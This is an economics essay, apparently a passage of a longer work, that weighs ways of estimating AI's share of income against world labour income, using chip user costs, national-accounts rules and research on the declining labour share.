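Measured this way in 2023 dollars, American AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, more than the country's entire GDP. Another year at the same pace would take it above $800 trillion, several times what the world produces. The adjusted figure values 2025 output at 2023 prices, at which hardly anyone would have bought so much, so it isn't money anyone earned. Korinek and McKelvey also concede that a better benchmark score may not mean a more useful model. The income test compares what AI and people earn in the same year, so an estimator should use the unadjusted $251 billion.

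#### Do the chip makers count?

According to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, while AI chip makers were supplying a build-out worth about $100 billion. An estimate of income paid to AI systems that includes chip makers could therefore be much larger than one that stops at the data centre.

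It seems better to stop counting at the data centre and leave out chip makers' income. A cloud company buys chips to rent them out and earns back their price over several years. Including the chip makers' income would therefore count the cost of each chip twice, once when the chip maker sells it and again as the cloud company recovers it. GDP does contain this repetition, which is one reason economists also calculate net figures. Chip makers are also paid for making machines, before any AI system has done any work with them.

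AI suppliers' sales are a poor guide to value added. According to Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*, Goldman Sachs found that American AI infrastructure companies had raised their yearly revenue by $400 billion since 2022, but that AI had lifted real American economic activity by only about $160 billion.

### What the owners of AI capital earn

The $251 billion is a gross return, like GWP itself, because Korinek and McKelvey do not subtract the fall in the value of the chips. A net figure would be far lower. Citing Exponential View, 李 reports that depreciation on AI infrastructure should come to about $111 billion in 2026, and that quarterly AI revenue exceeded depreciation for the first time in the first quarter of the year. Sales were running at $175 billion a year in June, which leaves $64 billion a year after depreciation. Energy and staff costs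 must also come out of that, so the net return is presumably smaller still and could be negative. Exponential View also expects the big cloud companies' AI-related investment to total about $2 trillion by the end of 2026, of which only about $535 billion is above their earlier trend. Depreciation of $111 billion looks about right for the $535 billion if the equipment lasts around five years, but low for the full $2 trillion.

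Company profits don't measure the income paid to AI systems. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and made an operating loss of $567 million. Those expenses include rent on other companies' chips, much of which is a return to AI capital that belongs to somebody else. They also include the cost of developing future models, which national accountants would treat as investment. If that cost was $5 billion, for example, moving it out of expenses would turn the loss into a surplus of about $4.4 billion. Another $2 billion of the expenses went to matching employees' donations to charity, which had nothing to do with producing AI services.

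When a company owns its chips and doesn't rent them out, there is no payment to observe, so economists estimate the chips' *user cost*, which is roughly the rent that would make them worth owning for a year.

### What people would have earned for the same work

A law firm pays $10 to have an AI system translate 1,000 pages of foreign-language documents. A human translator would have charged $30 a page, or $30,000. How much should count as income paid to the AI system?

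The AI's owners received at most $10. The replacement measure gives $30,000, but the firm would never have paid that. It would probably have picked out the 50 most important pages and paid a translator $1,500. So an estimate that prices everything the AI did is 20 times as large as one that counts only the work people would otherwise have done. Using today's wages is also a problem, because if every firm in the world had to replace its AI systems with people tomorrow, there would not be enough translators or programmers, and their pay would rise well above current rates.

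This measure does not shrink when AI gets cheaper. If the price of the translation fell from $10 to $1, AI's sales would fall by 90% even though the machine did the same amount of work. Someone who wants to know how much of the world's work machines do might reasonably prefer the $1,500 figure.

This way of counting does not fit Barnett's wording, though, because the test concerns shares of GWP, and the $1,490 difference between what the firm paid and what it would have paid is not AI's income. Some of it may become higher profit for the law firm or lower bills for its clients. Shares calculated this way need not add up to 100%, and AI's share alone could exceed 100% of GWP.

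There is no standard worldwide estimate of replacement wages, but sales figures give a rough sense of scale. Customers now spend $175 billion a year on work done by AI. If people would have charged ten times as much for that work, AI income would be $1.75 trillion. For AI income to match world labour income, they would have to charge about 350 times as much. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that buyers may eventually compare AI's price with a person's wage instead of the price of last year's model. AI prices might then stop falling, or even rise, which would bring sales closer to replacement wages.

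### In-house, free and older systems

A lot of AI work never produces a sale that an estimator could find. For example, if the accountants in the earlier toy economy took over the AI company, the 24 that its owners received would become part of the accountancy firm's profit, and outsiders could not tell it apart from the rest.

Korinek and McKelvey's method copes with this better, because a chip uses electricity whoever owns it. But it measures what the computing costs, which may differ greatly from what the AI is worth to its user. If an oil company spends $1 million running a model that saves it $50 million, Korinek and McKelvey would value the AI service at $1.5 million. The rest would stay in the oil company's profit. When AI labs use their own models to develop the next ones, Korinek and McKelvey keep that work on the island as part of training, since counting it as a service as well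 would count it twice.

The answers differ even more when use is free. Suppose a student uses a chatbot all year without paying, and the computing costs the AI company $5. Sales are zero, Korinek and McKelvey would value the service at $7.50, and the company's owners are $5 poorer. Free use can be a serious expense. OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion of cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites, though free users account for only part of that.

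If nobody pays for a chatbot, it is hard to see how anything has been "paid to" the AI system. Including unpaid services would not be absurd, since national accountants impute a rent to people who own their homes. But they don't impute a value to free chatbots, so adding the $7.50 to AI income would count an amount that GWP leaves out. If the company sells advertising beside the chats, as OpenAI now does, it makes sense to count that revenue as AI income because the model attracts the audience, even though advertisers are the ones paying.

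The older recommendation systems that choose which posts, films and advertisements people see fail Barnett's GPT-3 standard, because they can rank videos but can't write a letter or answer a question about history. American official definitions of AI are much wider. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) reproduces the Census Bureau's definition, which includes predictive analytics, machine vision and speech recognition. An official estimate of AI income on that basis could be far too large for Barnett's purpose.

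Figures for "generative AI" come closer to the GPT-3 standard, though they include image and voice generators that may not meet it. Estimates based on electricity can't be limited to systems that meet the standard, because you can't tell from a chip's power use whether it is running a chatbot or ranking advertisements. Korinek and McKelvey's total probably includes some of both.

Deciding what counts as AI income will also get harder as companies replace their older systems. Suppose a social network sells $100 billion of advertising and uses a traditional ranking model to match the ads to users. None of this counts as AI income. The network then replaces that model with a language model that easily passes the GPT-3 standard, and still sells $100 billion of advertising. Depending on the estimator, AI income might rise by only the few billion dollars it costs to run the new model, or by the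 whole $100 billion.

### AI income beside world labour income

The table compares each figure with world labour income of $62 trillion in 2025.

| Measure of AI income | Billions of dollars | Share of world labour income |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 run rate (You and Bye) | 105 | 0.17% |
| The same, October and November 2026 | 131 | 0.21% |
| Generative AI sales outside China, year to June 2026 (Business Engineer) | 110 | 0.18% |
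| The same, June 2026 run rate | 175 | 0.28% |
| Generative AI market, rounded up (You and Bye) | 200 | 0.32% |
| Value added, United States, 2025 (from Korinek and McKelvey) | 262 | 0.42% |
| Gross return to AI capital, United States, 2025 (Korinek and McKelvey) | 251 | 0.40% |
| Net return to AI capital, June 2026, upper limit (from 李) | 64 | 0.10% |
| Replacement wages, if ten times sales | 1,750 | 2.8% |

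Value added is larger than sales here because Korinek and McKelvey include training, free use and in-house use, none of which customers buy. Normally it should be smaller, as it was in the example. Korinek and McKelvey's figures cover only the United States, so the world total must be higher, but even doubling the $251 billion would give 0.8% of world labour income. The $251 billion is about 2% of the $12.4 trillion that American employees earned in wages and salaries in 2024.

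## Can AI's contribution be separated from that of other capital?

When an AI lab rents chips from a cloud company, the rent shows roughly what those chips earned. But much AI capital is never rented. Google runs its models largely in its own data centres, so the data centres' earnings are included in Google's profit, along with those of its offices, older software, brand and market power in search. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, point out that capital is usually not rented, because most producers own theirs.

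The national accounts don't help much, because they sort this income by form of payment rather than by the kind of asset that earned it. In the American figures for 2019 that Karabarbounis reproduces, corporate profits were $2.47 trillion, rental income was $685 billion and interest was $515 billion, with another $3.48 trillion for depreciation. A bank might have earned its interest on a loan for a warehouse or for a rack of chips. A BEA paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, therefore looks for AI's effects indirectly, in the accounts of whole industries. It finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result is weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

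### What AI hardware has to earn

In place of the missing bill, economists use the asset's user cost:

user cost = value of the asset × (required return + depreciation − expected price gain)

The required return is what the owner could have earned on another investment of similar risk. Depreciation is the fraction of its value that the asset loses each year. (Karabarbounis and Neiman use a longer version that includes taxes.)

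Wachter and Wachter (2026) connect this cost to income in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. A company keeps buying chips as long as it expects the next one to earn more than its user cost, so the last chip it buys should earn about that cost.

Suppose the world's AI hardware is worth $1 trillion, its owners require a return of 10%, and prices are steady. The hardware has to earn $250 billion a year if it loses 15% of its value each year, and $400 billion if it loses 30%.

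For chips, a depreciation rate of 30% a year is probably more accurate than 15%. BEA calculates the depreciation rate of software by dividing 1.65 by its expected life in years, and Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, applies the same rule to data. Under this rule, a five-year life gives a rate of 33%, while a rate of 15% would imply that chips last eleven years, which seems far too long. But AI hardware also includes buildings, cooling and power lines, which outlast several generations of chips and lower the average rate.

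The price term raises the income a chip has to earn. A landlord who expects a building to gain value can accept a lower rent, but chips lose value as better ones arrive and old designs get cheaper. Say a chip costs $100 today. In a year, an identical new one will cost $80, and a used one will sell for 15% less than that, or $68. The chip has to earn $42 over the year to cover the $32 loss and give its owner a $10 return. Using the 15% alone would have given $25. The opposite mistake is to add the price fall to a depreciation rate that already allows for chips going out of date, which counts the same loss twice.

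Because chips lose value so fast, the return investors require matters less for them than for most other assets. If a $100 chip depreciates by 30% a year, raising the required return from 5% to 10% raises its yearly cost from $35 to $40. The same change raises the yearly cost of $100 of office building, which depreciates by 2% a year, from $7 to $12. So disagreements about AI hardware will mostly concern how long it lasts, rather than the required return, which will be the main dispute for the rest of the capital stock.

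User cost is an awkward measure of AI income because most of it may only pay for replacements. Of the $400 billion, $300 billion makes up for lost value. The income test uses gross figures, so AI's measured income rises when its chips go out of date faster.

The other problem is that user cost measures what the hardware needs to earn, which may differ from what it actually earns. Wachter and Wachter warn that the biggest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. If customers lost interest in AI tomorrow, the formula would still attribute hundreds of billions of dollars in income to the existing chips.

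### How much AI hardware is there?

No official statistic measures the value of the world's AI hardware, but a few American companies buy most of it and publish their spending. Wachter and Wachter collected the figures below, in billions of dollars. Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
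| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

These totals cover all capital spending worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, offices, and data centres for ordinary cloud computing. They also leave out some AI hardware. Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller data-centre companies spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, and Oracle's figures exclude chips that its customers supply. The totals also exclude Chinese companies. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their 2025 figures miss the second half of that year.

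One way to isolate AI is to assume that the five companies would have kept spending $155 billion a year without it, and count only their spending above that. Adding the five smaller companies gives AI investment of $88 billion in 2024, $264 billion in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026. A much more generous method counts everything all ten companies have spent since 2022. The table adds each year's spending to what remains of the earlier stock and uses a required return of 10%.

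| What counts as AI hardware | Yearly depreciation | Stock at end of 2026 ($ billion) | Yearly user cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending above the old level | 15% | 890 | 220 |
| Spending above the old level | 30% | 830 | 330 |
| All spending since 2022 | 15% | 1,460 | 365 |
| All spending since 2022 | 30% | 1,260 | 500 |

So $1 trillion is a reasonable round number for the stock, and its user cost is between 0.4% and 0.8% of world labour income. Even the lowest row may be too high for now, since some of the 2026 spending is on unfinished data centres. Exponential View's figure for spending above trend was also lower, at $535 billion, presumably because it allowed ordinary spending to grow.

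Korinek and McKelvey used the market rents of chips to estimate that American AI computing earned about $207 billion in 2025, after paying for electricity and data-centre staff. The user-cost method gives a lower figure. Counting only the spending above the old level, the hardware in place at the end of 2025 had a user cost of $85 billion to $130 billion, and some of that hardware was abroad. The generous count would close the gap, but only because it treats Amazon's warehouses as AI. On the narrower count, the chips seem to have earned well above their user cost.

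### Income that belongs to nothing in particular

Economists found a similar gap long before the AI boom. Karabarbounis and Neiman applied the user-cost formula to the American private economy from 1960 to 2016. They started with value added and subtracted employees' earnings and the user cost of computers and software, other business assets, and housing. They called the remainder *factorless income*. For the required return, they used the yield on ten-year government bonds minus expected inflation.

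In the business sector, excluding housing, this remainder averaged just under 20% of value added between 1960 and 1980. It fell to about zero in the early 1980s and had recovered to around 15% by the 2000s. If it is still 15%, it is roughly $3.3 trillion a year, 13 times Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP. How an estimator classifies this income could easily affect the estimate more than anything known about AI.

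Karabarbounis and Neiman first consider the possibility that this income is pure profit, which companies earn when they have the market power to charge more than their costs. They are sceptical, because profits would then have tended to rise when interest rates fell, with a correlation of −0.91. Landlords' profits would have followed the same pattern. When they replace the changing interest rate with a constant 5%, most of the rise in profits since the early 1980s disappears. They also question some well-known evidence that companies' markups over cost have soared since 1980, because the rise almost vanishes once costs include selling and administrative expenses.

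The money might instead be the return on capital that statisticians have missed, such as brands and know-how. This explanation is fairly plausible for recent decades, when the missing capital would need to be worth between half a year's and two years' output. For the 1960s it would need to be worth about three years' output, more than half of all the capital in the country. Karabarbounis and Neiman find that hard to believe, though they accept that other assumptions might give a smaller figure.

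They favour the view that the bond yield is the wrong measure of the required return. Assuming a steady profit of 6%, they calculate the return that would account for everything else. It stays between about 5% and a little over 10% for half a century, while the bond-based rate rises by nearly ten percentage points around 1980 and then falls back towards zero. They can't explain why the gap between the two changed so much, and they describe the evidence on investors' appetite for risk as mixed.

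To see what this means for the income test, suppose an online retailer has value added of $100 million and pays its staff $38 million. It owns $50 million of AI chips, which lose 30% of their value a year, and $150 million of warehouses, which lose 2%. At a required return of 10%, the chips cost $20 million a year and the warehouses $18 million, which leaves $24 million of value added after wages and capital costs.

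| What the $24 million is | AI income | Warehouses | Pure profit | Pay of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from market power | 20 | 18 | 24 | 38 |
| Return on trained models that the accounts missed | 44 | 18 | 0 | 38 |
| Sign that investors require 22% | 26 | 36 | 0 | 38 |

If the accounts missed some trained models, AI earns more than the staff do, and the company passes the income test. It fails on the other two readings, and an estimator could not tell from its books which reading is right. The first row is also debatable, because a company may have market power only because its AI is better than anyone else's, in which case the $24 million looks like AI income too.

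### Software as an investment

Accounting rules can also move income from labour to capital. BEA used to treat software that companies bought as an everyday expense, like electricity. In 1999 it began to treat software as an investment, and in 2013 it did the same for research and artistic works such as films. It applied both changes to earlier years too.

Suppose an insurer pays its staff $60 million and spends $10 million on software. Under the old rule, its value added is $100 million after subtracting the software, so labour's share is 60%. Under the new rule, the software counts as an investment and isn't subtracted, so value added rises to $110 million. The extra $10 million all counts as capital income, and labour's share falls to about 55% even though staff are paid the same.

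Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, find that this change in the rules explains the entire fall in the American labour share. According to a 2019 draft of their paper, software, research and artistic works grew from 8% of American investment in 1947 to 27% in 2017, so the new rules raise capital income far more in recent years than in early ones. In that draft, their measure of the labour share falls from 54.2% to about 51% over those 70 years under the current rules, but has no trend when they undo the changes. Research accounts for the decline before the 1980s and software for the decline since.

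Koh and colleagues object mainly that BEA credits all of the added income to capital. Founders and employees often accept lower pay in return for shares, and together they own about 52% of a typical young start-up. Wages make up about 59% of what American companies spend on research. Crediting labour with 59% of the added income makes the decline disappear again. Koh and colleagues conclude that the fall in the labour share is a result of accounting and needs no economic explanation.

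That conclusion seems too strong. Companies did invest more in software, and it kept earning them money after the year they bought it. Karabarbounis argues against subtracting investment from income because the owners will profit from the investment later, and this applies to software as much as to machines. The old rule can also hide automation. If the insurer sacks clerks who earned $10 million and spends the money on more software, its value added under the old rule falls along with its wage bill, so labour's share falls only from 60% to 56%. If value added had stayed at $100 million, the share would have fallen to 50%.

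Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the 59% for research also holds for software, or whether the people who do the work get a matching share of the returns. Their explanation also doesn't cover shorter swings in the labour share, such as its rise in the late 1990s and its drop in the 2000s. Their data stop in 2017, well before the labour share's recent record lows.

The 59% looks especially unsuitable for AI. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for 2025, computing for training and research cost about $110 billion, while all the staff who built and ran AI services cost $11 billion. Splitting the income in proportion to these costs would give over 90% of it to capital.

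When accountants treat training as an investment, a model adds to capital income in the year its developer trains it, before any customer has used it. This affects the income test because a lab that spent heavily on a model that turned out to be useless would still have raised measured AI income that year. The $110 billion is more than two-fifths of Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP.

### The new international rules

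The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts will make AI somewhat easier to find in the statistics. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the relevant chapter, classes AI as a special type of software and encourages countries to report it separately, as an "of which" line under software.

That line would give the value of AI programs but not the income they generate, so anyone estimating that income would still need the user-cost formula. It would also leave out most of the hardware. The draft classifies equipment with built-in AI as equipment, so a self-driving lorry's software would count as part of the lorry.

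Some of the draft's other rules could affect the size of the AI line. Under the draft, countries should value training data separately from the model, but they may include the data's cost in the model's value if the developer assembled the data for that model and can't reuse it. Two similar models could therefore have quite different values. The draft also allows a long service life for programs that improve as people use them. A longer life lowers depreciation and user cost. A long life seems an odd assumption for chatbots, which developers tend to replace within a year or two.

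The new rules also treat data as a separate asset if its owner will use it for more than a year. The United States still follows the 2008 edition, and Santiago Calderón gives 2029–2030 as the target for switching. In his experimental estimates, American organisations invested $875 billion in 2024 in data and databases they produced for themselves, and the stock was worth $1.97 trillion. He values the data at what it cost to produce, starting from the pay of the people who collect and organise it.

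With a 10% required return and his depreciation rate of one-third, the user cost of that stock is about $850 billion a year, more than even the generous estimate for AI hardware. Some of this data trains AI models, but much of it is ordinary records kept by accountants, payroll clerks and office staff. Counting all data as AI capital could more than double the estimate of AI income, even with no change in the estimated amount of AI hardware.

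The switch will probably lower the measured labour share as well, in the same way as the earlier changes for software and research. Adding $875 billion would have raised American GDP by about 3% in 2024. If employees were receiving 53% of GDP beforehand, they would receive about 51.5% afterwards, for the same pay. (The true effect would be slightly different, because the accounts treat government investment differently.)

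### A robot's body and its software

Even if statisticians solved all these problems and knew the value of every chip, program and building, they would still have trouble separating the contributions of a machine's parts when those parts are useless on their own.

A robot picks $100 of fruit a day. It would pick nothing if either its software or its body were removed, so each seems responsible for the whole $100. But those two contributions add up to $200, twice the value of the fruit.

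Economists usually avoid this problem by asking how much one more unit of each input would add. If a farm can swap a little of one input for a little of the other, and doubling both inputs doubles the output, then paying each input for what its last unit adds uses up exactly the value of the output. But each robot needs one body and one software licence, and a spare body can't replace a missing licence, so what an extra unit of either adds depends on which is scarce. With ten bodies and twelve licences, an extra body adds $100 a day and an extra licence adds nothing. With twelve bodies and ten licences, an extra licence adds $100 a day and an extra body adds nothing.

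Software makes this harder still, because copying it costs almost nothing. Once the program exists, twice as many bodies running it can pick twice as much fruit. Paying for what each body adds would then use up the whole $100, leaving nothing for the software. Its owner gets paid only if they can stop people from copying it. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's terms, that income is closer to profit from market power than to an ordinary return on capital.

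If robot bodies rent for $40 a day and only one company sells the software, that company can charge up to $60 a day. If a rival then gives away an equally good program, the software's income falls from 60% of the total to nothing, although the robots pick as much fruit as before. Eventually, fruit gets cheaper. If one manufacturer sells the whole robot for a single price, there is no separate payment for the software.

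The economist Jakub Growiec has proposed a framework that at least assigns each part to a category. He divides production into hardware, which carries out physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Hardware includes human muscle as well as machines, and software includes human thought as well as computer programs. Production requires both hardware and software, but within each group people and machines can replace one another. The fruit-picking robot's body replaces the picker's arms, and its program replaces the picker's judgement.

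Suppose that 60% of an economy's income goes to software in this broad sense, and that AI earns a third of that. AI then earns 20% of total income and human thinking earns 40%. The other 40% includes the income from robot bodies and manual labour. This rule is consistent, but an estimator still needs a way to calculate the 60%, and a robot with one owner and one price involves no separate payment for its software. The estimator also has to decide where to count the chips that run the AI, since they are machines but do no physical work beyond computing.

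Other economists separate AI from ordinary capital by assumption. In Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, companies build up AI capital and physical capital as two different stocks. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, go further and treat AI as "artificial labour", which works like labour but which people can own and accumulate like capital. They first combine human and artificial labour into one bundle:

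M = [(1 − β)·a^θ·L^ρ + β·Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is human labour and Λ is the capacity of artificial labour. β is the share of tasks that AI performs, a^θ is the boost that AI gives to human workers, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the two kinds of labour replace each other. Physical capital then works with the two kinds of labour combined.

If both kinds of labour are paid for what their last unit adds, the formula implies that AI earns more than people when

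β·Λ^ρ > (1 − β)·a^θ·L^ρ

Physical capital no longer appears, so anyone who accepts this model could apply the income test without dividing up the earnings of warehouses, robot bodies or anything else outside the bundle. If AI and people each did half the tasks and AI gave workers no boost, the test would be met once Λ exceeded L.

The hard part is measuring Λ, which has to reflect both the quality and the quantity of AI. Korinek and McKelvey give two growth rates for American AI, one adjusted for quality and one not, which show how much the adjustment can matter.

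## Does a falling labour share show that automation is advancing?

The labour share has been falling, but this does not by itself show that automation is advancing. Several other things can also lower the labour share, and economists have found the causes hard to tell apart. Timothy Taylor, who edits an economics journal, notes on his blog Conversable Economist that some researchers already use the labour share alone to gauge automation. A respectable theory supports this approach, and the labour share is much easier to measure than the capacity of AI.

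### Tasks that people lose and gain

The theory treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of making a shirt, which includes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. If a shirt company has ten tasks that each earn a tenth of its value added, and people do six of them, labour's share is 60%. If a machine takes over the sewing, the share falls to 50%. If the company then starts selling online and hires people to run the website, it has eleven equal tasks, people again do six, and labour's share rises to about 55%.

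Acemoglu and Restrepo call it *displacement* when machines take over a task people did, such as sewing, and *reinstatement* when people gain a new task, such as work on a website. Improving a machine at a task that machines already do causes neither. A faster loom replaces an older loom rather than a weaver, so it has little effect on labour's share.

Tasks don't always keep equal shares of income, because wages and the cost of capital change. The general formula is

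labour share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × (r/w)^(1 − σ)]

Γ is roughly the fraction of tasks that people do. w is the wage and r is the cost of capital, adjusted for the productivity of workers and machines respectively. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one task with another when relative costs change. If σ is 1, the cost term drops out and labour's share equals Γ. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8, so labour's share rises slightly when wages increase relative to the cost of capital.

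Acemoglu and Restrepo cannot observe Γ directly, so they infer changes in it from the part of the change in labour's share that wages and capital costs don't explain. Suppose labour's share in an industry falls by 5%, from 60% to 57%, while wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. With σ at 0.8, the wage rise alone would have raised labour's share by about 0.8%, so the change in tasks must have lowered it by 5.8%. They repeat this calculation for every industry and average the results over five years, counting negative results as displacement and positive ones as reinstatement. If an industry automates some tasks and adds others in the same five years, the calculation captures only the net effect, so the estimates of displacement and reinstatement may both be too low.

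| United States, change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of displacement on labour demand | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Effect of new tasks on labour demand | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of output per person | 2.4% | 1.54% |
| Growth of total pay per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

Machines took over tasks throughout the forty years to 1987. This displacement alone would have cut labour demand by 0.48% a year, or about 17% over the period, but new tasks made up for nearly all of it. A steady labour share is therefore poor evidence that automation has stopped. After 1987, displacement sped up and new tasks slowed down, which together lowered labour demand by about 10% over thirty years. Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at about 1.1% a year.

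The same two forces affected different industries in the nineteenth-century United States. Labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, as farmers bought horse-drawn reapers and harvesters. Labour's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as factories created new kinds of work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimates for 1987–2017 against more direct evidence. They found that tasks shifted away from people more in industries with more robots, more routine jobs or more automated machinery, and towards people more in industries with many new job titles and occupations. Explaining the changes in the labour share without any shift in tasks would also require productivity growth several times faster than America has had. This is good evidence that their measure picks up some real automation, though it may also pick up other things.

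### Other ways to lower the share

A bakery has value added of $100,000 and pays its staff $60,000. Its only rival closes, so it raises its prices, and value added rises to $120,000 with the same staff on the same pay. Labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, though no machine has taken over any of the staff's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method would count this as displacement. They accept that changes in mark-ups over cost, or in employers' power to hold down pay, could distort their results, but leave the problem to later work.

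The best-known estimate of mark-ups has the opposite weakness, in that it could count automation as market power rather than market power as automation. De Loecker and colleagues found that the average American mark-up rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, point out that this method lets technology change over time but not differ between companies. If large companies automated faster than small ones, the large companies' mark-ups would appear to rise even if they had not changed.

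Labour's share also falls when business moves to companies that pay out less of their income in wages. Suppose two companies are the same size, and one pays 70% of its value added to staff while the other pays 40%. Together they pay 55%. If the second grows to three times the size of the first, they pay 47.5%, though neither has changed how it works. Grossman and Oberfield describe a study of American manufacturing between 1967 and 2012, which found that labour's share rose at the typical factory but fell overall, because output moved to factories with low labour shares, and those shares fell further as the factories grew.

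The reason those factories grew is less clear. Automated production often has high fixed costs that only a large company can afford, so automation may have caused the concentration. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power might both be responsible.

Workers have also lost bargaining power. About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, but only 6% did by 2019. If unions had kept wages higher, labour's share would have been higher too, provided companies couldn't easily replace expensive workers with machines. But the labour share has fallen in most large economies, and Conversable Economist reasonably objects that weaker American unions can't explain a decline in Italy or India. It is also unclear whether American employers face less competition for workers than they used to, since several studies find that employment in local labour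 markets has become less concentrated in a few companies.

Moving work abroad can look much like automation in the accounts. If a shirt company closes its sewing room and buys sewing from Vietnam instead, labour's share of its remaining value added may fall as if it had bought a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that offshoring lowers their measure of the tasks people do, though mostly in different industries from those that automated. Imports of finished goods from China did not affect this measure.

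Housing can lower the labour share without any change in how people work. When rents rise faster than other incomes, more of GDP goes to landlords and, as imputed rent, to homeowners, many of whom are workers. But housing can explain little of the recent record lows in the US, because the BLS series leaves out owner-occupied homes.

Apart from the accounting change for software, part of the decline may come from business owners relabelling their pay as profit to save tax. Jared Bernstein, an economist who worked in the Biden administration, reports in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that two tax researchers, Zidar and Zwick, attribute about a third of the American decline to this relabelling.

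### Too many explanations

These explanations can't all be as important as their supporters think. One study that Grossman and Oberfield review attributes 59% of the American decline since 1980 to an ageing workforce that changes jobs less often. Another attributes about half of the global decline to cheaper capital goods, and a third attributes most of the American decline to rising concentration. Adding these estimates is crude because they cover different places and periods, but their sum exceeds 100% even before counting the effects of unions, trade or tax. Across the whole literature, Grossman and Oberfield put the total at three or four times the actual decline.

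One reason is double counting. Cheaper computers might lead a company to replace clerks, help it outgrow its rivals and let it charge higher mark-ups. If three researchers each measured one of these effects, they could count the same part of the fall three times. Researchers may also have dropped ideas that predicted a rising labour share, because they were looking for causes of a decline.

The third reason is that many studies compare industries or companies with one another and then apply the result to the whole economy. Suppose a new tool lets workers in one industry do twice as much per hour. Their wages hardly change, because wages depend on what other industries pay, so each unit of work costs the industry about half as much. If companies can't easily use more labour in place of machines, labour's share of that industry's income falls. If every industry gets the tool, wages eventually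 double, a unit of work costs what it did before, and labour's share returns to where it started. A researcher who compared industries would see the lowest labour shares where the tool had spread furthest, and might wrongly conclude that it had lowered the share for the whole country.

In a well-known estimate, Autor and Salomons attributed a fall of about seven percentage points in the labour share across 19 countries to automation. Grossman and Oberfield think the pattern between industries behind this estimate could also have arisen from technology that made workers more productive and left the overall share unchanged.

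### Why pay and jobs can rise as the share falls

The average hourly wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If output is $100 an hour and labour's share is 60%, the wage is $60. If a machine lowers the share to 50% but raises output to $130 an hour, the wage rises to $65.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy where doubling labour and capital doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If labour's share is above that level, people are doing tasks that the country's plentiful machines could do better. Automating some of those tasks raises output enough that wages rise, even though workers receive a smaller share of output.

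They estimate that labour's share is above this level in the United States and in all eleven other rich countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in labour's share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. On this basis, the falling share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, labour's share rose slightly between the mid-1990s and about 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

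The mechanism is more convincing than these figures. The largest term in the formula behind them multiplies labour's share by the logarithm of capital per hour, which depends on the units used to measure capital. If there is $200 of capital for each hour of work, the logarithm is 5.3. If the same amount is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm is −1.6, and the term implies that a falling share *lowers* wages. The formula in effect assumes that a dollar of capital can do about as much of a task as an hour of work, and there is no obvious reason to believe that.

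Autor and Kausik also assume that technology or investment caused the fall, so their paper can't show that automation lowered the labour share. If companies had instead used market power to take a larger share, as the bakery did, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to go down. A higher average wage also doesn't mean that everyone gains, and they expect that pay could still fall in some industries.

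Employment need not fall either. As in the toy economy that doubled in size, total pay can grow while labour's share shrinks, through more jobs, higher wages or both. One study that Grossman and Oberfield review found that French companies that adopted robots hired more people while paying workers a smaller share of revenue. Another study of French companies found that robots reduced employment, once the researchers accounted for growing companies being more likely to buy them.

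### The American fall of 2025 and 2026

*Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) reports that labour's share of American business output was 55.3% in early 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7%. That fall of about 2.6 points in eighteen months is as large as Karabarbounis's measures typically show for a decade, though BLS may have revised the earlier figure since. Companies were adopting AI quickly over the same period, so AI is an obvious possible cause.

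Most of the long decline came before early 2025, though. Scheid gives an average labour share of 61.7% for the 1990s. The share has fallen 9 points since then, and 6.4 of those points had gone by early 2025. Much of that earlier fall happened in the 2000s, long before useful chatbots were available.

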